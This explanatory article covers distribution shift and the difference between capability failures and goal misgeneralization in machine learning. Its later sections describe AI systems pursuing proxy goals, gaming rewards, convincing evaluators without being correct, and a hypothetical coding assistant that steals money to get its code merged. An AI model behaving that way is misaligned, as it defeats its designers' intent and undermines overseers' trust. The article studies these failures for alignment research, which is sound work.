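# Out-of-distribution failures in machine learning: telling capability failures from objective failures, and detecting both

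## What it means to be out of distribution

People train a machine learning system on examples and then use it on new cases. A probability distribution describes what the system could encounter and how often each thing occurs. An input or a whole situation is *out of distribution* when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. A difference between the distribution in training and the one in testing or use is a *distribution shift*. Systems often do worse after a shift, sometimes much worse. The reasons vary, so it helps to specify what has shifted and relative to what.

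### The assumption behind a held-out score

A classifier maps an input X, such as a photograph, to a label Y, such as "pedestrian". Its training examples are pairs drawn from a distribution P(X, Y). Training is a search for a function f with a low average loss over those examples, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where L measures how wrong an answer is. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) call this average the empirical risk and contrast it with the true risk, the expected loss over the distribution that actually generates the cases.

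Engineers test a classifier on examples held out of training. If those examples are independent draws from the training distribution P, their average loss approaches the expected loss under P as their number grows. To apply this estimate to Q, the distribution of data the classifier receives in use, engineers must also assume that training cases and later cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the "closed-world assumption". D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a held-out test as a kind of contract that covers only average performance on future data from the training distribution.

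For example, suppose 99% of the photographs in both the training set and the held-out set show daylight scenes and 1% show night scenes, and the classifier gets every daylight scene right and every night scene wrong. Its held-out accuracy is 99%, but its accuracy would be zero if it were used only at night. The held-out set included night scenes, but they counted for only 1% of the score because they were as rare there as in training. The score does not measure performance on kinds of scenes that never occurred in training.

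"Out of distribution" also needs a reference point. Safety engineers define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work, and it rarely matches what the training data cover. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it for the model to learn it. Both signs are unfamiliar to the model, but the car is supposed to handle only the European one.

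### Agents bring about their own distribution

An agent is a system that acts, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, the designers supply a *reward*, a number that scores what happens after each action, instead of the correct action for each situation. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition probability P(s′|s, a) for the next state, and a reward function.

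In this frame the thing that has a distribution is a whole course of events. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, then the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … has the probability

P(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · …

The probability of a trajectory is a product of terms for the starting situation, the world's response to each action, and the agent's policy. The distribution of trajectories can shift if any of these changes. One odd action can take an agent into a state it never visited in training, where its next action is more likely to be poor too, and errors can build up over the sequence. This doesn't happen with a photograph classifier, because its answer for one picture doesn't affect which picture it receives next.

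Hodge and colleagues treat "out of distribution" as a property of an agent's interactions with its environment, and note that recognising it may take a sequence of observations. They distinguish shifts in what the agent senses (a robot trained by day and run at night) from shifts in how the environment behaves (tyres with a different coefficient of friction).

For large language models, it is hard to say which distribution is the training distribution, because developers train these models in stages, first on a huge body of text and then on narrower data that shape how the model answers. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate definition for each stage, under which an input is out of distribution with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if its probability density falls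 below a threshold τₖ. A request in a minor language could be in distribution for the first stage but out of distribution for every later one. The same paper points out that a stage's data are often only partly observable, so someone diagnosing a failure may have no representative sample to compare with. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the target distribution for a deployed language model includes goals and ways of interacting as well as inputs, and it does not stay fixed.

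### Covariate, label, concept and semantic shift

For classifiers there is a standard vocabulary. It rests on the fact that a joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Covariate, label and concept shift are each named for the factor that changes. Their definitions below follow Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*.

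- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. A camera system trained by day goes to work at night. The pictures look different, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.
- *Label shift*: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Pneumonia becomes more common in winter, while each case looks on an X-ray as it would have in summer.
- *Concept shift*: P(Y|X) changes, so that the same input calls for a different answer. A language model trained before 2023 may still name Paris Saint-Germain as Lionel Messi's team.
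- *Semantic shift*: classes arrive that training did not contain, as when a classifier for cats and dogs meets a fox.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines semantic shift as the case where every label in the test data had probability zero in training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats it as one of two independent kinds of shift. In the other, anything about the image except its category can change. Suppose a classifier was trained on pictures of dogs but not foxes. If it is shown a dog in thick fog, there is still a right answer and it should give it. If it is shown a fox, even in a photograph that otherwise resembles the training pictures, every available answer is wrong, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says the model should not make a prediction.

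Covariate shift can make a classifier less accurate even though the correct rule has not changed. The classifier has learned only an approximation to that rule, and training made the approximation good where examples were plentiful.

Whether to expect covariate or label shift depends partly on the direction of causation. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) draw on earlier work by Schölkopf and colleagues to match label shift to problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift to problems where the input causes the label. Both shifts change the distribution of inputs, so they can look alike from the inputs alone, but they need opposite treatment. Under label shift, P(Y|X) changes as well. During a pneumonia epidemic, for example, a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia than before,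 even though the disease causes the same symptoms.

Researchers use these terms loosely, so anyone reading another person's diagnosis should check what the terms mean there. Tamang and colleagues treat concept shift and semantic shift as the same thing. Hodge and colleagues illustrate "label shift" with a new class and, for agents, call a change in the environment's dynamics "semantic".

### A disease rate that falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 50

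Label shift is the easiest of these to illustrate with numbers. Suppose a disease classifier flags 90% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Its developers tested it on a set of people half of whom had the disease. A clinic then uses it to screen a population in which 1 person in 50 has it.

Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier's sensitivity and specificity do not change under label shift. The classifier's output depends only on its input, and label shift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged among ill people and among healthy people. So the classifier still has a 90% chance of flagging an ill person and a 10% chance of flagging a healthy one.

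In the balanced test, 500 of every 1,000 people are ill. The classifier flags 450 of the ill people and 50 of the healthy ones, so 90% of its 500 flags are correct. In the clinic, 20 of every 1,000 people are ill. The classifier flags 18 of the ill people and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only about 16% of its 116 flags are correct.

Accuracy is 90% in both places, but a rule calling everybody healthy would be 98% accurate in the clinic. The classifier's probabilities also need correcting. Moving from even odds to odds of 1 to 49 divides every patient's odds of illness by 49. If a well-calibrated classifier gives a 90% chance of illness in the balanced test (odds of 9 to 1), the same score in the clinic corresponds to odds of 9 to 49, again about 16%. Illness is more likely than not in the clinic only if the original score exceeds 98%.

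Because the error rates carry over, the clinic can find the new rate of disease without any confirmed diagnoses. If q is the rate, the share of patients flagged must be 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). The clinic observes 11.6%, and solving gives q = 2%. The method of Lipton and colleagues extends this calculation to many classes by solving a system of linear equations. It requires that training included every class that now occurs, so it fails if a new class has appeared.

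The performance of real medical classifiers changes with class frequencies, as expected from the arithmetic. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and tested them first on balanced data and then on data with class ratios of up to 10 to 1. Without recalibration, accuracy changed by as much as 0.18 and the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by as much as 0.46. Adjusting the networks to an estimate of the new class frequencies cut the expected cost of their decisions by a quarter on average. They also surveyed 53 publications that used the same data and found only one that mentioned recalibration.

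In a competition reported by Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, eleven teams built detectors for early cancerous change in the oesophagus from a training set in which about 1 image in 20 was positive. The organisers resampled the test images to 100 normal ones for each positive, then measured the share of alarms that were correct at a threshold that catches 90% of the positives. Several detectors separated positive from normal images well overall, but for most of them the share of correct alarms was low.

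### When old and new inputs do not overlap

Label shift is tractable because the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Concept shift is harder, and Chen and Xia (2026) argue in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that its usual definition fails in the cases where it would be most useful.

The usual measure averages the difference |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| between the old setting's labelling rule, f_S, and the new setting's rule, f_T, over the inputs of one of the two settings, for example the new one. Suppose the old data cover only adults and the new data include children. Averaging over the new inputs then requires a value of f_S for children. But a distribution determines the conditional probability P(Y|X = x) only where it puts some probability on x. The old distribution puts none on children, so any value of f_S for them is consistent with it. The average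 can therefore be almost anything, and no amount of data from the old setting would help to estimate it.

Chen and Xia replace the measure with one built on optimal transport, which finds the way to rearrange one distribution into another with the least movement. The rearrangement pairs old inputs mostly with nearby new ones, and the measure compares the labels across each pair. Every quantity in the new measure is defined wherever the data lie, so one can estimate it from samples. The new measure agrees with the older one when the two input distributions are the same, the labels are deterministic, and a smoothing term in the transport calculation is switched off.

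The new measure can apparently show concept shift even when the rule relating inputs to labels has not changed. If the risk of a disease rises steadily with age, and the procedure pairs a child of 15 with an adult of 20, their labels will differ a little under the same rule. The measure counts this difference as concept shift, and the amount depends on how someone chooses to define distance between inputs. The measure is computable, but it does not fully answer the original question of whether the rule has changed. The training data cannot answer that question for inputs they never covered.

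### Underspecification

A trained model still gives an output on out-of-distribution inputs. When several different learned functions fit the training data equally well, which is called *underspecification*, the data don't determine what that output will be. D'Amour and colleagues apply the term to the whole procedure that produces a model. They call a procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same held-out performance.

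Their simplest case is a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns, a transmission rate β and an average duration of infection D. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 1.3 per day with D = 1 day and β = 0.35 per day with D = 20 days both give growth of 0.3 per day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 58%. A fitting program may return either one, depending on where it starts its search.

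They found the same thing in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies performed almost identically on held-out photographs, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They then ran stress tests, which probe a model on deliberately altered inputs. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, and a copy's rank on the ordinary test did not usefully predict its rank on the altered images. Two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings.

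Average accuracy on the pixelated images was about 20%, down from 76%, and nearly all of that fall was common to every copy. Underspecification therefore explains the spread between copies but not most of the fall.

In a medical example closer to ordinary use, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a classifier that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The versions differed only in random initialisation at the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Two versions were almost equally well calibrated on all four familiar camera types but differed clearly in calibration on the new one.

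Underspecification differs from a conflict built into the data. Doctors sometimes ink the skin around a lesion they suspect, and in such data the ink really does predict cancer. A classifier that uses the ink gets a better held-out score, so further training on the same data reinforces its reliance on the ink, and two training runs should share the defect. When the data don't settle whether a model should use a cue, runs may differ, and retraining with new seeds can expose this. D'Amour and colleagues call their sets of retrained models a conservative indicator, and agreement between seeds doesn't rule out underspecification, because the training method may favor the same solution each time.

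These experiments date from 2020 and used models that are small by current standards. The problem persists in larger models. Yang and colleagues cite later work on language models by Reizinger and colleagues, which argues that models with equal test loss after fine-tuning can behave very differently on real tasks.

### The warehouse robot

The same gap can arise in what an agent is trying to achieve. In a hypothetical example, a team uses reinforcement learning to train a robot to bring parcels to a red bin, rewarding it whenever a parcel lands in the bin. The parcels, the obstacles and the robot's starting point vary between runs, but the bin is always in the north-east corner. By the end of training, the robot delivers parcels reliably, including in new runs in the same warehouse.

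The team wanted parcels in the red bin, but a policy of carrying them to the north-east corner would have earned the same reward in every run. The corner is a *proxy*, a goal or cue that coincides with the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. No number of held-out runs can distinguish the two policies, because the bin is in the corner in all of them.

The team now runs two tests. In the first, the team dims the lights and leaves the bin where it was. The robot may deliver as before, or it may hesitate, clip the shelves and drop things. If it delivers, the team learns that the robot copes with poor light, but not whether it was heading for the bin or for the corner.

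In the other test, the lighting is normal but the bin has been moved. The robot may go to the bin, it may drive smoothly to the empty north-east corner and set the parcel on the floor, or it may circle, stall halfway and deliver nothing. The second outcome looks like an objective failure (competent pursuit of an unintended goal) and the third like a capability failure (no competent pursuit of any goal). Both give the same count of delivered parcels, so telling them apart requires a record of where the robot ends up over many trials.

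Classifying the type of shift does not help much in telling the two kinds of failure apart here. Dimming the lights and moving the bin both change P(X), but neither changes the right action for a given scene, as long as the camera still shows enough of it, so both count as covariate shifts. Observing the robot's destination once is not enough either. A robot that goes to the old corner may have been heading for the corner all along, or it may have been looking for the bin and failed to make it out against an unfamiliar wall.

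## How failures are classified and where the capability and objective split fits

Most classifications of failures in the literature address the data, the behaviour or the cause, and the split between capability failures and objective failures classifies behaviour. The same failure can be described in all three ways. Suppose the warehouse robot carries its parcel to the empty corner after the team has moved the bin. The data changed, because the bin now stands where it never stood in training. The robot's behaviour was to deliver competently to the wrong place. The cause was that training rewarded delivering to the corner as much as delivering to the bin.

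### Ten categories under three questions

Covariate, label and concept shift describe what changed in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds subpopulation shift, a change in the proportions of different groups, such as when a hospital starts treating more children.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides one step of an agent's interaction into five parts that can change: the starting state, what the agent observes of a state, how its policy produces actions, how the environment responds, and the reward. Moving the bin changes the starting state, and dimming the lights changes the observations. Knowing which part changed still isn't enough to predict whether a capability failure or an objective failure will follow. Identifying the changed part from an agent's data alone is also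 an open problem, according to Wibowo and colleagues.

Other classifications group failures by cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts five research problems by where an accident originates, and the first origin it lists is a wrong objective function.

The table below places ten categories under the three questions, with a made-up warehouse example for each.

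| Question | Category | Meaning | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed in the data? | Diversity shift | Features appear in one setting and not in the other | The night shift works under coloured lamps |
| | Correlation shift | A cue occurs in both settings but goes with different right answers | The corner is still there, but the bin has left it |
| | Subpopulation shift | The proportions of groups change | Heavy parcels become much more common |
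| | Transition shift | The same action has different effects | The wheels slip on a newly polished floor |
| What went wrong in the behaviour? | Capability failure | The system no longer acts competently towards any goal | The robot circles and delivers nothing |
| | Objective failure | The system stays competent and pursues an unintended goal | The robot takes every parcel to the empty corner |
| Why did the system learn this? | Underspecification | Several learned functions fit the training data equally well | The corner and the bin earned the same reward |
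| | Shortcut learning | The system relies on a cue that predicts the right answer without being what makes it right | The robot steers by a poster beside the bin |
| | Specification gaming | The reward is flawed, and the system scores well by unwanted behaviour | The robot drops one parcel into the bin again and again |
| | Mesa-optimization | Training produces a system that runs a search for ways to meet an objective of its own | The robot compares possible routes by how close each ends to the corner |

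Some terms classify failures in more than one way. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in its title for competent pursuit of a wrong goal, and traces this to training feedback that was correct but consistent with several goals. Applying the term therefore makes two claims, one about behaviour and one about its cause, and each needs its own evidence.

### From "malign failure" to "goal misgeneralization"

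Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this split in 2018, before it had its current name, as one between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, a system performs poorly because it can't handle a novel situation. In a malign failure, it continues to behave competently but pursues an unintended goal.

Christiano wanted guarantees about the worst case. He thought that eliminating benign failures there was probably neither necessary nor possible, but he was more hopeful about eliminating malign ones. He argued that training makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data, so whatever later produces competent misbehaviour must already be active in training, where researchers with good enough tools could find it. He admitted that the line between benign and malign failures is not always clear. For example, a system might predict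 what a person wants and then search for the plan that best satisfies the prediction. A slightly wrong prediction is a failure of competence, but it leads the system to competently pursue the wrong thing.

Engineers usually measure robustness as one number, the loss of performance after a distribution shift, which can be the same for capability failures and objective failures. In a short 2019 note called *2-D Robustness*, Vladimir Mikulik proposed using two axes instead, one for whether capabilities persist after the shift and another for whether the objective does. He acknowledged that there was no obvious way to measure either.

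Evan Hubinger, who had worked on the idea with Mikulik, built it into a tree of definitions in 2020. The main branches are two implications:

outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

Outer alignment means, roughly, that a model trained perfectly on its objective would have acceptable aims. A system has objective robustness if its behavioural objective (the goal that best describes what it does) agrees with the training objective, and capability robustness if it performs well on its behavioural objective even out of distribution. It is intent aligned if perfectly pursuing its behavioural objective would do nothing people would judge bad, and impact aligned if it actually does nothing they would judge bad. Under this scheme, a system that acts badly despite a sound training objective must lack objective robustness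 or capability robustness.

One reader applied the scheme to a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system. Her aims are fine, so by Hubinger's definitions she must lack capability robustness, but it is hard to say which capability she lacks.

In 2021, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco found a deeper problem with Hubinger's definition of the behavioural objective as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from a system's behaviour. If the procedure assumes that behaviour is optimal, everything has an objective that it pursues perfectly. A bottle cap is perfect at behaving like a bottle cap, and a robot that drives in circles is perfect at driving in circles, so nothing can count as a capability failure. The procedure could instead allow for mistakes, but somebody would have to decide which odd actions are mistakes and which are preferences.

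Koch and Langosco contrasted two approaches to the problem. The objective-focused approach is to compare the system's goal with the goal of training. The generalization-focused approach, which they credited to Rohin Shah, is to predict how the system will behave on new inputs, and to talk about goals only where that helps the prediction. This second approach also requires less of the training objective, which has to produce good behaviour only on the training distribution, because how a reward function would have scored situations outside training cannot affect the trained model. Within this approach, Koch and Langosco placed failures on a spectrum between lost capabilities and a changed objective.

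The term "goal misgeneralisation" dates from 2022. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure" in an earlier version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then adopted the new term from Shah and colleagues. The term has since appeared in policy documents such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists goal misgeneralisation as one of two ways a model can acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions.

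The definitions still differ in what the system must be able to do. Shah and colleagues require it to be able to reach the intended goal in the new setting, but Langosco and colleagues do not. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) requires robust capability at some other goal. A robot that cannot distinguish the bin from a new wall and drives expertly to the corner could therefore be an objective failure under Langosco and colleagues' definition and a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition.

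### Ideal, design and revealed objectives

Objective failure is easy to confuse with specification gaming because in both, the system competently does something its designers didn't want. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing three objectives, a scheme they take from Ortega and colleagues. The ideal objective is what the designers want, the design objective is the reward or score they use in training, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, while objective failure is a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives.

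To tell specification gaming from a failure of generalisation, one can calculate the training reward in the situation where the system misbehaved. A high reward suggests specification gaming, and a low reward suggests some failure of generalisation. Suppose the team rewards the robot whenever a sensor in the bin registers a parcel. A robot that lifts one parcel out and drops it back in all day gets a high reward, and the fault lies in the sensor rule. The robot that carries parcels to the empty corner gets no reward.

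The two can also occur together, and specification gaming can occur without distribution shift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example under the name "goal misspecification". In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

The check works only if someone knows what the training feedback rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Training may have included so few harmful requests that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback about as well as the intended goal did, which would make this an objective failure. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers in training to put helpfulness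 above harmlessness. If those raters would have preferred the advice, the model behaved as the feedback had trained it to, and the fault was in the specification. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters were inconsistent on such requests, and Shah and colleagues did not decide which explanation was right.

Researchers often call a gap between the ideal and design objectives "outer misalignment" and a gap between the design and revealed objectives "inner misalignment". "Inner" also has a narrower sense, which Hubinger, Mikulik and others introduced in 2019 for *mesa-optimization*, in which training produces a model that itself searches over options and evaluates them against an objective it represents internally.

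An objective failure doesn't require the system to run a search. One robot might simulate twenty routes and choose the one that ends nearest the empty corner. Another might follow the east wall north until it can go no further, then drop the parcel. Only the first runs a search, but both leave parcels in the empty corner, and both count as objective failures. Observing a system pursue the wrong goal therefore doesn't show that it contains a planner. In 2021, Koch and Langosco avoided the phrase "inner misalignment" for their experiments because readers might have thought they had demonstrated mesa-optimization.

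### Diversity shift and correlation shift

One classification of data shifts looks as if it might predict which kind of failure will follow. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, start from the features behind an image. Some of them determine the right label, as the shape of an aeroplane does. Others, such as its colour, do not. Let z be a value of these other features, with density p(z) in training and q(z) in testing. Ye and colleagues put the values that occur in only one of the two settings into a set S, and those that occur in both into a set T. They then define

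diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Diversity shift measures how much is new or missing. Correlation shift measures how much the relation between familiar features and the label y has changed. The square root in its formula gives little weight to features that are rare in either setting. Both measures lie between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the task is to sort handwritten digits into classes A and B, and half the digits are red and half green in both training and testing. In training, 90% of red digits belong to class A and 90% of green ones to class B. In testing, the percentages are reversed. No colour is new, so the diversity shift is 0. For each colour, the label probabilities change by a total of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and the square root is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5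 × 1.6) = 0.8.

Correlation shift also explains how moving the bin can be a covariate shift and still mislead the robot. The right action for any given scene stays the same, but the relation between one cue in the scene and that action changes. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) attributes this change to a hidden variable that influences both the cue and the label.

Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 algorithms designed for out-of-distribution data, using four image collections dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. No algorithm did consistently better than ordinary training on both groups. Three ranked above it under diversity shift and two under correlation shift, but all five ranked below it on the other group. On coloured digits, ordinary training reached an accuracy of only 29.9%, where guessing would get about half right. It did worse than guessing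 presumably because the classifier was still sorting by colour.

That resembles an objective failure. Pairing correlation shift with objective failure and diversity shift with capability failure is only partly correct. The pairing is an inference from the two sets of definitions, as Ye and colleagues do not discuss goals.

Every objective failure should involve something like correlation shift, though the reverse inference is weaker. Langosco and colleagues say an objective failure requires training varied enough to produce robust capabilities, and a proxy that correlates with the intended objective during training but diverges from it later. The second condition is close to a description of correlation shift.

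Correlation shift can also cause capability failures. For example, a robot may have learned to find its way by the colours of the shelves. If the staff swap the shelves, the colours no longer mark the same places, so the robot gets lost and delivers nothing.

Diversity shift can cause objective failures as well as capability failures, because a new situation can separate the proxy from the goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small game where it gained reward for apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, leaving a board without monsters, which it had hardly ever seen in training. It then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

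The comparison is weakest for classifiers, which Ye and colleagues used in their experiments. Langosco and colleagues concede that capability and goal failures are hard to separate in supervised learning. An observer can see a robot's skills as it avoids shelves and keeps hold of its parcel on the way to the wrong corner, but a classifier only gives an answer. The coloured-digit classifier's answers can be described equally well as competent sorting by colour or as a failure to recognise shapes.

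### Why objective failures may be worse

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas incompetence leads only to accidents. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which one agent fails in both ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each incorrect one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

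When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 in this game. When they gave the agent a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully past the obstacles and got a large negative score, even though its observations included its rewards.

*2-D Robustness* draws the consequence that more robustness is not always better. It may be safer for a system to become confused in a new situation than to remain competent at the wrong thing. A small calculation shows when this is so. Let c be the chance that a system achieves what it aims at, let G be the value of achieving it, and let B be the value of a bungled attempt. The expected result is

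c·G + (1 − c)·B

Raising c slightly changes the result by the increase times (G − B). More competence therefore does harm when G is less than B, which means achieving the wrong goal is worse than failing to achieve it.

That condition holds in the game with the spheres but not in some other cases. A parcel left in the wrong corner is no worse than one dropped halfway, and may be easier to find. In CoinRun, the best-known demonstration by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earns nothing whether it runs past the coin or dies on the way. Incompetence can also be the more harmful failure, as when a car doesn't recognise a pedestrian. Christiano himself thought that benign failures could be catastrophic if the stakes were high enough.

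The argument is about how bad things could get as systems become more capable, and the evidence on that is mostly hypothetical. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant whose learned goal is to have people click the "merge" button on its code. The assistant starts by writing useful code and ends up stealing money to bribe them. They call the story quite implausible as written, but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. Another reason for concern, from a commenter on *2-D Robustness*, is that capability failures might go away as models grow while alignment failures get worse.

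Some recent measurements point the other way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing something unintended or by being erratic. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that differs from one attempt to the next. Across multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questions, the share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

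This weakens the prediction that growth leaves only objective failures, but bias and variance don't correspond exactly to the two kinds of failure. A model that picks the same wrong option on every attempt at a chemistry question, or a robot that always jams in the same doorway, has high bias but isn't necessarily pursuing anything. The tasks were also fixed benchmarks, with no deliberate shift away from the training data, and the models date from 2025. The results give reason to doubt that capable systems always fail coherently, but they don't show how bad the coherent failures would be.

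### Is there a clear divide?

Commenting on Hubinger's tree in 2020, Rohin Shah, who wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, doubted that there was a clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness, and preferred not to separate them as sharply as Hubinger did. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity.

The doubt is reasonable because one can also describe many objective failures as missing skills. A robot can be better or worse at delivering to the bin wherever it stands, and it may improve gradually as training includes more bin positions. Koch and Langosco granted that their agents had, in a sense, failed to learn the capability of pursuing the coin. They found it more natural to say that the agents had learned to avoid obstacles and get through the levels, but had learned the wrong objective.

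The second description is more natural, and it also lets an observer predict more. If she knows that the robot is heading for the north-east corner, she can predict where it will go from a new starting point and what it will do if someone blocks its usual aisle, whereas if she knows only that it can't find the bin, she can predict only that the bin will stay empty.

Some failures are also clearly capability failures. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* gave the example of robots that plan their movements by search. Their programmers write the objective explicitly, so there is little doubt about what it is. These robots often do badly in unfamiliar surroundings because the search cannot find a good plan. The same commenter thought that people can often tell incompetence from a wrong objective by experiment, for example by giving a language model a different prompt or a little more training. Such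 experiments help because the original behaviour alone does not settle what a system's goal is.

Newer work on planning agents gives Shah's doubt some support. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set themselves a target, estimate whether they can reach it, and then pursue it. An agent with a deluded estimate may choose a target it should have rejected, and may also fail to reach it. Reducing these delusions reduced both kinds of failure, because judging whether a target is feasible is itself a capability. The paper still accepts the split as a sensible abstraction of behaviour.

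A shared cause of this kind counts against treating capability and objective as separate parts of the machine. Behaviour can still be sorted, since a robot that arrives at the wrong corner behaves differently from one that never arrives, whatever the cause. A bigger problem for the split is that one robot may do both. With the bin moved, it might reach the old corner in 60 trials out of 100, find the bin in 25 and stall in 15. Calling the robot an objective failure or a capability failure would leave out how often each outcome occurred.

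## Measuring how much capability is lost

To measure how much performance the warehouse robot loses, the team can count the parcels that reach the bin in its old place, then move the bin and count again. Most robustness tests follow this pattern. An evaluator scores a system on familiar and unfamiliar cases, using the same task and scoring rule, and compares the scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases and scoring rules that lets different teams make the same comparison.

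A falling score is evidence of lost capability only if the system was still pursuing the intended objective.

### Corrupting familiar images

The easiest way to get unfamiliar test cases is to corrupt familiar ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation photographs. The corruptions include noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. They change the pixels but not the objects or their correct labels, so ImageNet-C is a deliberate covariate shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark should measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it was not trained on.

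Some corruptions do more harm than others, so they compare each classifier with AlexNet, an early deep network. Let E(s, c) be a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where both sums run over the five severities. The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, which means that its corruption errors averaged about 77% of AlexNet's. It does not mean that ResNet-50 got 77% of the corrupted images wrong.

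A classifier can improve its mCE just by getting better at clean photographs. Suppose AlexNet's error rate in fog averages 80% over the five severities and a newer classifier's averages 60%. The newer classifier's corruption error for fog is then 75. But if their error rates on clean photographs are 43.5% and 23.9%, as AlexNet's and ResNet-50's are, fog adds 36.5 points to AlexNet's error and 36.1 to the newer classifier's, so it harms them almost equally. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each classifier's clean error before dividing. By that measure, robustness barely changed between AlexNet and the ResNets, and if anything declined.

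ImageNet-C was still in use in 2026, when *Suppress and Diversify* reported mCE on it and on two newer collections. One has ten further corruptions, and the other has twelve that imitate effects in three-dimensional scenes. Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) noted that researchers had prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, so it named the source of its AlexNet figures.

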